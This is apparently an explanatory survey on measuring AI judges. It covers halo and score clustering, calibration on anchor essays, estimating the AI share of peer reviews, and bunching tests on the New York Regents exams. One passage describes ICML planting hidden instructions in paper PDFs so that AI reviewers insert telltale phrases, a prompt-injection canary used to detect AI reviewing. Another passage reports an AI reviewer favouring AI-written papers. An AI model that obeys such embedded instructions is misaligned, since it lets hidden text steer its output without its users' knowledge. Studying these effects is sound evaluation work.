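The usual remedy for halo is to ask for each sub-score in a separate call, so that the judge's earlier scores aren't in its context. Sunkavalli tried this with six cheap judges on 125 essays. The median halo fell from .31 to .16, and five of the six judges improved. Five calls cost more than one, and the test didn't show that the separate scores were closer to human ones. Changing the prompt can also change a judge's severity, so operators who switch to separate calls should measure it again. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*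 found that short keyword lists usually worked better than long descriptions for scoring single traits, while longer descriptions often helped with overall scores.

### Favourite numbers

AI judges use some numbers far more often than others, whatever the scale. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, had GPT-5-mini score the same 2,284 answers on different scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave 79% of them a 5. On a deliberately odd scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave 58.5% of them a 7.0. As a percentage of the range, a 5 out of 5 is 100 but a 7.0 is 80, so the judge appears much harsher on the second scale. A scale from 1.3 to 2.04 distorted the converted scores little, because the judge's most common score there, 2.0, is close to the top.

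Telling the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct or excellent answer reduced the share of scores that differed from the 0–5 results by more than 10 percentage points. That share fell from 65% to 3% on mathematics problems, but only from 97% to 72% on open-ended requests, perhaps because it is harder to say which open-ended answers are excellent.

The average score can hide clustering. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 graded answers from the Thai bar exam on a scale with half-point steps. All 15 of its scores in one comparison were either 3.5 or 7.5. Its average over a larger set was an unremarkable 5.03, but it almost never gave an answer a score of about 5. The legal reasoning in its comments was coherent, so reading them would not have revealed the clustering.

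Sato, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether alignment causes the clustering. Alignment is the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. They had versions of four small open models (Gemma, Mistral, Llama 3 and Qwen 2) from before and after alignment score translations from 0 to 9. The scores varied widely before alignment, but afterwards many clustered around 8, even for languages where the human scores had quite different distributions.

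They measured the pile-up with excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a bell curve and high when most scores share one value and a few lie far from it. For translations from English to German, it rose after alignment from 0.3 to 128 for Gemma and from 0.4 to 53 for Mistral. The human scores had a kurtosis of 1.5. Kurtosis rose in all 12 tests on grammar corrections but in only 15 of the 28 on translations. Some of the variety before alignment may have been noise from models that didn't understand the task. The aligned versions correlated better with human scores in 24 of the 28 translation tests, and all four exceptions involved Gemma.

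Kurtosis is a poor way to detect clustering in general. A grader that gave half its essays 3.5 and the other half 7.5 would have the lowest possible kurtosis. The chance that two randomly chosen essays get the same score is a better measure, because it rises whether scores cluster at one value or at several.

Sato and colleagues tried three remedies on the aligned models. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, spread the scores out but didn't make them more accurate. Reweighting the scores to fit the distribution of human scores cut Mistral's kurtosis on the German translations from 53 to 3, but also lowered its correlation with human scores from .20 to .15. They found changing the scale the most promising, though the gains were modest and no scale suited every model. On the German translations, Gemma did best on a scale of 1 to 100, Mistral on 1 to 5, and the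 other two on 0 to 9.

### Wider scales and full distributions

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that on a scale from 1 to 5, a judge based on Llama 70B gave the better of two answers a higher score only 50% of the time, largely because many scores were tied near the top. A wider scale seems the obvious way to reduce such ties.

AI judges scoring from 0 to 100 use far fewer than 101 levels. In *The Format is the Filter* (Gondara, Novikova and colleagues, 2026), three judges scored 15,406 chatbot answers on this scale. Each judge used only 33 to 37 of the values, and between 75% and nearly 100% of the scores were multiples of five. The paper calculates the effective number of levels as 1 divided by the chance that two randomly chosen answers get the same score. By this measure, the scale from 0 to 100 was equivalent to 7 to 10 equally used levels,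 compared with 3 or 4 for a scale from 1 to 5.

With the extra levels, two or more answers tied for the best score on 40% to 47% of prompts, instead of 60% to 66%. But when Gondara and colleagues trained models on the answers that one judge had rated highest, they couldn't detect any difference between the two scales. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that AI scores agreed best with human scores on a scale from 0 to 5. An operator can reasonably choose either kind of scale, as long as it stays the same and has ordinary endpoints.

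A better way to break ties is to use the probabilities that the judge model already assigns to every possible score before it writes one. The operator normally sees only one score, often the most likely. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, averaged all the scores, weighted by their probabilities. In their illustration, two answers both have 5 as their most likely score, but their averages are 3.84 and 3.31, so the first ranks higher.

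Using the average score identified the better answer more often than using the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time from 1 to 9, using the average raised accuracy from 84% to 88%. The most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs, and the average identified the better answer in 72% of those. Random guessing would have been right in half of them, so breaking ties accounts for nearly all of the gain. Widening the scale to 99 levels while still using the most likely score did not reduce GPT-4o's ties.

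The method works less well if the judge reasons in writing before it scores, because the probability is then usually concentrated on one number. For GPT-4o, the standard deviation of the probabilities was less than half as large after written reasoning. Some providers don't reveal the probabilities, but averaging the scores from several calls at a normal temperature gives roughly the same result. Neither version corrects severity, because if a judge's whole distribution is a point too high, its average will be too.

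### What repeated scoring can't fix

Generalizability analysis estimates how much each source contributes to the variance of the scores. A crossed design with repeats makes this possible, because the analyst can compare scores that differ in only one respect. Sunkavalli's figures for the Portuguese essays are:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between essays on the same prompt | 13,716 | 56.7% |
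| Differences between prompts | 836 | 3.5% |
| Overall severity of the judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge's severity on particular prompts | 245 | 1.0% |
| Judge's reaction to particular essays | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Differences between repeated calls | 1,877 | 7.8% |

Averaging repeated calls reduces only the last of these. With one call, a judge's score typically differs from the score the whole panel would give by about 98 points, the square root of the sum of the last four variances. Averaging an unlimited number of calls to the same judge would reduce this to 88. Averaging one call from each of three different judges would reduce it to 57, because their individual severities and reactions partly cancel. But the 12 judges' scores were almost 90 points below the human scores on average, and adding more judges like them wouldn't change that.

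Developers often report how consistent a judge is with itself. In generalizability analysis the measure for this is dependability:

φ(k) = σ²_essay / (σ²_essay + σ²_repeat / k)

Here σ²_essay is the variance between essays, σ²_repeat is the variance between repeated calls, and k is the number of calls averaged. With the figures in the table, φ is .88 for one call and .96 for three. The formula contains no term for severity, so a judge that is 189 points too harsh can have as high a φ as one that is exactly right. Setting the temperature to zero can bring φ close to 1 with a single call, since the judge then gives nearly the same answer every time.

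The judges were highly dependable but not as accurate as people. For each set of English essays, Sunkavalli measured how closely the average of a judge's three scores matched the trained raters' scores. The best judge had larger errors than a second human on three of the four sets.

### Calibrating on anchor essays

The simplest way to correct severity is to subtract the judge's average error on the anchor essays from its later scores, as prediction-powered inference does for pass rates. On Portuguese essays outside the anchor set, this reduced the judges' typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100.

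The gains level off because judges and humans still disagree about individual essays by about 159 points after the correction. With n anchors, the estimate of the average difference has a standard error of about 159/√n, or 50 points with 10 anchors and 16 with 100. Combining this error with the 159-point disagreement reproduces the audit's results almost exactly. So 30 anchors are nearly as good as 100 for correcting individual scores. But estimating how inflated the scores are takes more anchors, because the margin of error for severity is still about 57 points with 30 anchors and 31 with 100.

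More elaborate corrections helped little. Linear equating, which also stretches the judge's scores to match the spread of the human scores, left an error of 154 points, compared with 160 for the simple correction, but the samples are too small to show a clear improvement. Matching the two distributions percentile by percentile increased the error to 178 points because it also copied chance features of the 100 anchors.

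Calibration makes the most difference at a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, the severe judge Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays that the human scores would have passed, and wrongly passed 1%.

Both figures are shares of all the essays. After calibration on 100 anchors, wrong fails fell to 10% of the set but wrong passes rose to 16%, so about one essay in four was still on the wrong side of the pass mark. Some of these errors come from the human scores, which are also unreliable. But on one set of English essays with trained raters, a second human wrongly failed only 4%, while the median uncalibrated judge wrongly failed 66%. A calibrated judge can give a reasonable estimate of a group's average, but a person should still decide whether an essay near the pass mark has passed.

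## Peer review: estimating machine-written reviews and their effect on scores

Auditors can compare an AI's essay grades with trained raters' scores. Peer review is harder to audit because reviewers often disagree about the same paper, and many now use AI to write part of their reviews.

### How far human reviewers disagree

In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions. One committee rejected about 57% of the papers that the other accepted. The committees accepted slightly under a quarter of submissions, so if they had chosen at random, one would have rejected about 77% of the papers that the other accepted.

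Individual scores are noisier than committee decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) collected the reviews of 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, which uses a scale from 0 to 10. Human scores had a standard deviation of 1.9, but the paper's figures imply that the standard deviation of the 50 papers' average scores was only about 1.25. With about four reviews per paper, roughly three-quarters of the variance in individual scores must come from reviewers disagreeing about the same paper. Two reviewers' scores would then correlate at about .23, and the average scores of two separate groups of four reviewers at about .5.

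Part of this disagreement arises because some reviewers are harsher than others, which a conference can try to correct for. In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, fitted a model that treated each score as the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's usual leniency and noise. A reviewer's leniency is hard to estimate because each reviewer scores so few papers. According to ICLR, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews for its 2026 conference, or about four each. Even if all reviewers were equally harsh, their averages over four papers would typically differ from the overall average by nearly a point, so a low average is weak evidence that a reviewer is harsh.

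Conferences also rely on discussion and on senior staff. At ICLR, senior area chairs and programme chairs help calibrate the recommendations of the area chairs, who weigh up the reviews of each paper. Reviewers can revise their reviews after the authors reply, but 75% to 81% of reviews stay the same, according to earlier research cited by Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*

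The best available reference for judging an AI reviewer's scores is therefore the average of several human scores for the same paper. Even an excellent AI reviewer would agree with that average only moderately.

### Estimating the AI share from word frequencies

Liang and colleagues, whose estimate for ICLR 2024 appeared earlier, treat a set of reviews as a mixture of human and AI sentences. Let α be the share of sentences that AI wrote or substantially modified. If P(x) is the probability that a human would write sentence x, and Q(x) is the probability that an AI would, the probability of finding x in the mixture is

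(1 − α)·P(x) + α·Q(x)

The log-likelihood adds up the logarithms of these probabilities over all the sentences:

L(α) = Σ log[(1 − α)·P(x) + α·Q(x)]

The estimate is the value of α that makes L(α) largest, which is the share that best explains the whole set.

A simple version uses a single word. Suppose "commendable" appears in 0.1% of human sentences, 2% of AI sentences, and 29 of 10,000 sentences from new reviews, or 0.29%. The expected share is 0.1%·(1 − α) + 2%·α, which equals 0.29% when α is 10%. This is the Rogan–Gladen correction again, applied to a judge with 2% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity that labels a sentence AI-written if it contains the word.

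The word "commendable" can't be used to identify which sentences AI wrote. If AI wrote 1,000 of the 10,000 sentences, about 980 of its sentences wouldn't contain the word, and about 9 human sentences would. An estimate based on one word is also imprecise, because chance alone would typically move the word's count by about 5 and the estimated AI share by nearly 3 percentage points.

Liang and colleagues therefore used all adjectives except technical terms. They measured how often each one appears in ICLR reviews from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT, and in reviews they generated with a language model. To get P(x), they multiplied the human frequencies of the adjectives in a sentence by the probability that each of the other adjectives would be absent. They calculated Q(x) the same way from the AI reviews. If one adjective is 20 times as common in AI text and another is 5 times as common, a sentence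 with both counts as about 100 times as likely in AI text as in human text.

This multiplication assumes, incorrectly, that words occur independently, so the method needs testing on mixtures with a known AI share. In tests with shares from 0% to 25%, the estimates were within 1.8 percentage points for ICLR and NeurIPS reviews and 2.4 points for reviews from the robotics conference CoRL. The best method that classified each text separately had errors of up to 6.2 points on the ICLR reviews. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (Liang, 2026) reports that three other detectors gave almost the same estimate whatever the true share was. In another of Liang's tests, common detectors labelled more than half of a set of essays by non-native English writers as AI-generated.

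In the first year after ChatGPT's release, the estimated share ranged from 6.5% at CoRL to 16.9% at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. At ICLR it rose from 1.6% in the last reviews before ChatGPT to 10.6% a year later. The 1.6% is presumably error, since hardly any reviewers could have been using AI then. The share did not rise significantly in reviews for the Nature group of journals.

The estimate can be high even if reviewers made every judgment themselves. Having AI correct a review's grammar barely raised the estimate, but when AI expanded a human outline into full sentences, the method counted nearly all of the resulting text as AI-written.

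The estimate also depends on the AI text used for comparison. Newer models may favour different words, and reviewers who read a lot of AI text may start using its vocabulary. An auditor should therefore generate new reference reviews with current models and repeat the test on mixtures with a known share of AI text.

### Newer estimates

Later studies find much more AI use, though they count different things. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) estimated that reviewers wrote at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews with AI assistance. They ran GPTZero on every review and subtracted the average share it had flagged in the years before ChatGPT. This corrects for false positives but not for AI text that the detector missed. Sharma and colleagues applied the mixture method to each review separately and counted those with an estimated AI share above 15%. By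 that measure, 26.65% of ICLR 2025 reviews were AI-assisted, almost twice the share of the year before.

*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that AI wrote 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews entirely and had some part in more than half. Pangram sells the detector behind these figures. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector with its own on the reviews of about 600 of the conference's papers. Pangram's detector classified 24% of these reviews as fully AI-generated. *Sem-Detect* classified only 5% that way and labeled most of the difference as human reviews refined by AI. Nobody knows the true labels, but both detectors found some AI involvement in most reviews (56% and 66%), so that conclusion is safer than any figure for fully AI-generated reviews.

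The machine-learning conference ICML allows a comparison of three methods. For its 2026 conference, it banned some reviewers from using AI and let others use it to understand papers and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, report three measures of AI use under the ban:

| Measure | Result under the ban | Main weakness |
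|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions in each paper's PDF, telling an AI to include two unusual phrases | 1.5% of reviews contained them | Misses reviewers who didn't upload the PDF or who rewrote the output |
| Anonymous survey after the review process | 22.5% of reviewers said they had used AI | Reviewers may not admit it, and ICML excluded those it had caught |
| Pangram's detector on a sample of reviews | 48% were not fully human-written | The detector makes errors, and permitted grammar checkers may trigger it |

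The hidden instructions almost never produce a false accusation. ICML designed them so that the chance of even one across about 53,000 reviews was roughly 1 in 10,000. But they miss most AI use. The same test flagged only 2.9% of reviews by people allowed to use AI, although 91.5% of those who answered the survey said they had used it. An organiser could reasonably punish a reviewer based on the hidden phrases, as ICML did, but they are a poor way to estimate how common AI use is.

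### How AI models score papers

To see how AI rates papers, researchers ask models to review submissions that already have human scores. Fichtl and colleagues did this with the unrevised versions of the 50 ICLR papers in their sample.

| Reviewer | Mean score (SD) | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Correlation with average human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 4.3 (1.9) | 5.18 | 3.65 | – |
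| GPT-5 | 6.8 (1.0) | 7.29 | 6.41 | .62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.9 (0.8) | 8.00 | 8.03 | −.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 7.9 (0.7) | 7.95 | 7.86 | .13 |

All three models scored papers far higher than the human reviewers did, but GPT-5's scores were still useful for ranking. By the rough estimate above, a single human reviewer's scores would correlate at only about .35 with the average of four others, so GPT-5 may have ranked the papers better than a typical reviewer. Llama's and Qwen's scores hardly distinguished accepted from rejected papers.

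The standard deviations make GPT-5's scores look more compressed than they are, because the human figure of 1.9 includes disagreement between reviewers, while GPT-5 reviewed each paper only once. The average human score per paper had a standard deviation of about 1.25, not far above GPT-5's 1.0. Comparing the score gaps between accepted and rejected papers also favours the humans, because area chairs based their decisions partly on the human scores.

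Not all models are lenient. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers lower than humans did, by 0.45 points in 2023 and 0.54 in 2025, while Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.50 to 2.43 points higher. The choice of papers may explain part of GPT-5.4's result. The ICLR 2025 sample gave equal weight to rejected papers and each of three levels of accepted ones, so about three-quarters of the papers had been accepted, and AI reviewers tend to inflate the scores of accepted papers less.

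Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, compared LLM and human scores for 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, of which 100 were rejected, 100 were accepted for posters, and 100 were accepted for talks, the highest level. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave rejected and poster papers about the same scores as humans did but were harsher on the talks. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more lenient at every level. GPT-5.4's low average in the other study therefore partly reflects its harshness towards the best papers, but its scores for rejected papers show that it lacks GPT-5's strong leniency.

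All three models scored accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none gave significantly different scores to posters and talks. The median of the human reviewers' average scores was 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for talks. Operators should therefore be more cautious about using AI scores to choose the best papers than to filter out weak ones.

Instructions don't reliably remove leniency. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to be critical and gave it an example paper for each possible score, using only papers on which all the human reviewers had agreed. The model still inflated the scores of weak papers, and its ratings changed considerably with the wording of the prompt.

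### Why a flat curve is stronger evidence than a high average

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o write complete reviews of 540 papers submitted to ICLR 2025. Nearly all its ratings were between 6 and 7, and its average rating barely changed with how good the human reviewers considered the paper.

A high average can have innocent explanations, such as human reviewers being too harsh or the model interpreting the scale differently. In either case, subtracting a constant from the model's scores would align them with the human reviewers' scores. A flat curve means the scores are extremely compressed, which subtracting a constant can't correct. An auditor can recognise this compression without knowing the correct average.

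A flat curve also makes the average error depend on the sample. Suppose a model gives every paper 6.5. It looks 2.2 points too lenient on papers that humans rate 4.3 on average, perfectly calibrated on those averaging 6.5, and one point too harsh on those averaging 7.5. Sharma and colleagues' results show the same effect. For papers without detectable AI text, GPT-4o's ratings were 1.62 points above human ratings in the general sample but only 0.71 above among accepted papers.

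When an auditor sorts papers by one person's score, regression to the mean flattens every curve, as it did with the essay graders. By the estimate from the 50 papers, a second human's score would rise by only about a quarter of a point for each additional point in the first. The auditor should therefore plot the AI scores alongside the remaining human scores and compare the two curves, rather than compare the AI curve with a perfect diagonal.

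A model with a flat curve may still be able to tell good papers from bad. Like the essay graders that favoured certain numbers, it may detect differences that its scores don't reflect. The written review can also be good even when the score is not. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews from well-paid experts, which editors and authors had considered unusually good. They found the AI reviews better on every measure they could construct.

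A rising curve isn't a guarantee either, because it applies only to the kind of paper tested. *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) built a reviewer from the model DeepSeek-R1, and the reviewer's scores correlated at .50 with human scores on 100 ICLR papers. When it compared human papers with AI-written papers on the same topics, the AI papers scored higher in 66% of the pairs and lower in 26%, even though their experimental results were predicted by a model, not measured. Human judges didn't share this preference.

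### Do AI-assisted reviews raise scores?

Emi found that ICLR 2026 reviews with more AI involvement had higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were letting AI judge the papers. The scores would also be higher if AI-assisted reviews went to better papers, or if the reviewers who use AI were already more lenient.

Comparing reviews of the same paper rules out the first of these explanations, because the paper's quality is the same for every review. Russo Latona and colleagues found that AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 gave scores 0.14 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.19. When an AI-assisted review and a human review gave the same paper different scores, the AI-assisted score was higher 53.4% of the time.

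Sharma and colleagues show how much this comparison can change a result. They first compared averages across all ICLR 2024 and 2025 papers, then compared reviews within each of 10,945 papers that had both kinds:

| Papers reviewed | AI-assisted minus human, all papers | AI-assisted minus human, same paper |
|---|---|---|
| No AI text detected | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| AI-assisted | +0.63 | +0.34 |

AI-assisted reviews were about 0.4 to 0.5 points more generous than human reviews to the weakest papers and about equally generous to good ones. AI-assisted papers were more common among the weak papers, so they benefited more from this general leniency. This makes AI-assisted reviews appear to strongly favour AI-assisted papers in the first column. When reviews of the same paper are compared, the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers falls from 0.38 points to 0.10, which is compatible with chance.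 AI-assisted reviews also distinguished between papers much better than GPT-4o did alone, which suggests that many reviewers changed or ignored the AI's assessment.

Comparing reviews of the same paper can't rule out differences between reviewers. Liang and colleagues found more AI text in reviews submitted close to the deadline and in reviews by people who reported low confidence. A hurried or unsure reviewer might give a weak paper a middling score with or without AI. Comparing the same person's reviews before and after they started using AI would help, if the conference recorded who wrote each review.

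Detection errors could also create part of the difference in scores. "Commendable" is more common in AI text, but it is also a word of praise. If a detector relies on such words, it may mistake some favourable human reviews for AI-assisted ones, and the group labelled AI-assisted will then have higher scores even if AI has no effect.

A small difference in scores can change decisions. Russo Latona and colleagues matched papers that had exactly one AI-assisted review with similar papers that had only human reviews. For example, they could match a paper with human scores of 6 and 5 and an AI-assisted score of 8 with one that had human scores of 6, 5 and 7. Papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, and among borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points. This comparison has the same weakness, because the reviewer who used AI may have been lenient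 for other reasons.

Sharma and colleagues detected AI use in about 49% of the summary reviews that area chairs wrote for ICLR 2025. Among papers with the same reviewer scores, those with AI-assisted summaries had about 24% higher odds of acceptance. When GPT-4o made decisions on 230 papers from the human reviews, it accepted only 19%, while the area chairs had accepted 46.5%. The higher odds therefore probably don't come from area chairs copying the AI's decisions.

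### A randomised trial at ICML

Random assignment controls for differences between reviewers. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned ICML reviewers who were willing to work under either policy, placing 1,008 under a ban on AI use and 912 under limited use. On 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the scores differed by 0.002 points on a 1-to-6 scale (95% interval −0.067 to 0.071). In a separate test, the organisers randomly moved 1,686 papers to review under the ban. The acceptance rate was 27.0% for those papers and 26.5% for the others.

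This is strong evidence that allowing limited AI use didn't inflate scores, but weaker evidence about the effect of AI itself, because many reviewers used AI despite the ban. Pangram's detector classified 48.2% of reviews under the ban as human-written and 35.4% of those under the permissive policy, so the policy changed detectable AI use in only about 13% of reviews. If the policy affected scores only through those reviews, the average effect on them is the overall difference divided by 0.128, which gives an interval from about −0.5 to +0.6 points.

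The within-paper differences of 0.14 and 0.24 at ICLR equal about 0.08 and 0.14 on ICML's shorter scale, so the trial can't rule out either. The survey suggests a much larger change in behaviour, from 22.5% of reviewers using AI under the ban to 91.5% under the permissive policy. Those figures would narrow the interval to about 0.1 points either way, which would exclude the larger ICLR estimate but not the smaller one. But most respondents hadn't been randomly assigned, and many had used AI only to polish their writing.

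The trial also provides little evidence about reviews written entirely by AI, which both policies prohibited. A conference could study such reviews directly by adding an AI review to every paper. The AI conference AAAI did this in 2026, giving each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review one clearly labelled AI review. If the AI reviews include a score, organisers can compare it with the human scores for the same paper without guessing which reviews AI wrote.

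## Testing for scores that pile up at a pass mark

Small differences in scores matter most near a threshold, as they did for borderline papers at ICLR. A grader who knows the pass mark can change many results by adding a few points to work just below it. This barely affects the average score, but it leaves too few scores just below the mark and too many on or just above it, a pattern called bunching.

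### The New York Regents exams

High school students in New York State take the Regents exams, which are scored from 0 to 100. In the 2000s, students needed at least 55 in each of five core subjects for the basic diploma and 65 for a more prestigious one. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams. In mathematics and science, state rules required a second marking of any exam that scored from 60 to 64, and principals could order one for scores from 50 to 54.

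In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues analysed 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. The distribution of scores was smooth except around the pass marks of 55 and 65, where it had a gap just below each mark and a spike at or just above it. They estimate that teachers raised about 6% of all scores to reach a pass mark, including 44% of those that would otherwise have fallen just short. The share of these near-miss scores that teachers raised was 24% at the 10th-percentile school and 56% at the 90th, and no sizeable group of schools had a share close to zero.

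Students could hardly have aimed for these scores, because only the graders had the charts that convert raw points into final scores. The city's younger students also took tests with important cutoffs, but the state graded those tests centrally, and those scores showed no jump.

The Wall Street Journal reported the pattern in February 2011, and in May the state told schools to stop rescoring exams that had narrowly failed. In June 2012 about half the city's high schools tried central marking by teachers from other schools, and the rest followed in 2013. By then 65 was the only mark that mattered for most students. The table shows the estimated share of scores near 65 that teachers inflated:

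| June exams | Schools that centralised in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the rescoring ban | 17% | 13% |
| 2012 | 0.4% (central marking) | 12% (local marking) |
| 2013, all central marking | None detected | None detected |

The 2012 results are the most convincing because both groups of schools gave the same exams in the same month and differed mainly in who marked them.

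Dee and colleagues found no incentive that explained the practice. Teachers inflated 60% of scores near the pass marks before New York introduced its school accountability systems, and 42% afterwards. In a randomised trial of bonuses for better results, schools eligible for a bonus inflated 41% of these scores and the other schools 44%. Teachers probably wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. An auditor should therefore run the check even when a grader has nothing obvious to gain. An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points, but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10, perhaps because the student never had to relearn the basics.

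*The Long-term Consequences of Teacher Discretion in Grading of High-stakes Tests* (Diamond and Persson, 2016) found bunching above two grade cutoffs in Sweden's national mathematics tests for ninth graders. Students didn't know the cutoffs, which changed from year to year, so the bunching must have come from the teachers who marked the tests. In some places teachers raised scores by as much as eight points. They mostly helped students who had done worse than their earlier results predicted, and they didn't favour students by gender or immigrant status. Some of the inflated grades may therefore have reflected a student's ability better than the original score. But teachers didn't lower the scores of students who had an unusually good day.

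### Estimating how many scores moved

A bunching estimator compares the actual number of exams at each score with the number we would expect if nobody had moved any. It has four steps:

1. Use the marking rules to decide which scores graders could have moved, and where to. For Regents mathematics and science, this range is usually 60 to 65. In English, one extra essay point typically adds four points to the final score, so a 63 becomes a 67 and the range extends to 67 or more.
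2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts at all the other scores.
3. Use the curve to predict the counts inside the range.
4. Add up the missing exams below the mark and the extra exams at or above it.

Dee and colleagues did the second and third steps with a single regression:

F_s = Σ π_q·s^q + Σ λ_j·1[s = j] + ε_s

Here F_s is the share of exams with score s. The first sum is the smooth curve, a sixth-degree polynomial in s. The second sum gives every score j inside the range its own adjustment λ_j, so these scores have no influence on the curve. The last term is random error. λ_j is negative when score j has fewer exams than the curve predicts and positive when it has more.

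Suppose 10,000 students take an exam with a pass mark of 65, and the counts near the mark are:

| Score | 60 | 61 | 62 | 63 | 64 | 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected from the curve | 200 | 204 | 208 | 212 | 216 | 220 |
| Observed | 150 | 130 | 120 | 110 | 90 | 640 |
| Difference | −50 | −74 | −88 | −102 | −126 | +420 |

There are 440 exams missing below the mark and 420 extra at the mark. Both figures estimate how many exams graders moved, and they average 430, or 4.3% of all exams. The curve predicts 1,040 exams from 60 to 64, so graders raised about 41% of the near-misses. Dee and colleagues' formula also includes the exams expected at the mark in the denominator, which would give 34%. The inflation adds about 4 percentage points to the pass rate but only about 0.1 points to the average score.

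If graders moved scores up from just below the pass mark, the number of exams missing there should roughly equal the number of extra exams at or just above the mark. In the Regents data, the two numbers matched almost one for one across exams. A spike without a matching gap needs another explanation.

Chance can't explain an excess of 420, because a count of about 220 typically varies by only about 15. Weaker manipulation in a smaller set is much harder to detect. If there were only 1,000 exams and graders raised one near-miss in ten, we would see about 10 extra exams at a score where we expected 22, and chance typically moves that count by about 5. Even if the curve gave exactly the right expected count, an excess of 10 would barely reach the usual threshold for flagging a problem.

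The result also depends on the curve and the range. Choosing the range after seeing the spike can make the excess look larger, so it is better to derive the range from the marking rules, as Dee and colleagues did. Their results hardly changed when they used slightly different curves, and they found no significant excess or gap just outside the range.

### Density tests and discrete scores

Economists often use a simpler test that Justin McCrary introduced in 2008. It estimates how densely scores are packed just below and just above the cutoff. A difference larger than chance would explain suggests a jump in the distribution. The test doesn't estimate how many scores moved, and it can miss manipulation if graders push similar numbers of scores up and down across the cutoff.

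*Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (Cerqueti and Ventura, 2026) points out that McCrary's test and its main successors assume a continuous score, one that can take any value. An exam has no scores between 64 and 65, so an analyst can't compare scores any closer to the pass mark than those two, and neighbouring counts differ even when everyone is honest. In the example, the curve predicts 216 exams at 64 and 220 at 65. With ten million exams instead of ten thousand, that harmless difference would be about six standard deviations, and a simple comparison of the two counts would wrongly suggest manipulation.

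Brigham Frandsen's 2017 test for discrete scores compares the count at the cutoff with the counts on either side. If the distribution is nearly straight over three neighbouring scores, the middle score should have about a third of the exams at those three scores. In the example, if 224 students scored 66, the middle score of 65 has 67%. The analyst still has to decide how much the distribution could curve without manipulation.

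Converting raw points into final scores can also create spikes without any cheating. On the June 2004 biology exam, 1,820 students scored 77, while 915 scored 76 and 917 scored 78, because two raw totals converted to 77 and only one converted to each of the neighbouring scores. Dee and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the count at each score by the number of raw totals that converted to it. They also used only each student's first attempt, because students who retake an exam until they pass will pile up above the mark even without help from graders.

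These methods work poorly on the short scales that many AI judges use. A scale of whole numbers from 0 to 5 has six possible scores, which is too few to fit a meaningful curve around a pass mark of 4.

### Honest regrading can also produce a jump

Regrading only the near-misses creates a jump in the number of exams at the pass mark, even if every grader is honest. Suppose the pass mark is 65, 200 exams receive each score, and a school regrades only those from 60 to 64. The second grader gives half of them the same score, a quarter one point more and a quarter one point less. Of the exams at 64, 50 rise to 65, but none fall from 65 to 64 because the school doesn't regrade exams at 65. The school ends up with 150 exams at 64 and 250 at 65.

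Litschwartz (2018), in *Test Score Manipulation or Statistical Artifact*, simulated this effect for the June 2009 Regents algebra exam. In the simulations, honest regrading explained only 15% to 40% of the jump, depending on how consistent the marking was. It explained 32% at the consistency reported for the exam's written answers.

Dee and colleagues argue that honest regrading should leave other traces. In the example, regrading also lowers some scores to below the regraded range, leaving 250 exams at 59 and 150 at 60. The Regents scores showed no such pile-up just below 50, the bottom of the lower range that schools could regrade. On the English exams, one extra essay point would typically raise a 60 to 64, so honest corrections should partly refill the gap at 64, but that gap was slightly larger than the others. Inflation was also somewhat more common in English and history, where the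 state didn't require regrading, than in mathematics and science.

This evidence shows that honest regrading can't explain the whole pile-up, but it may explain some of it. The sharp fall in 2011 doesn't show how much, because a ban on rescoring stops both honest and dishonest changes. The estimates for mathematics and science are therefore probably somewhat too high.

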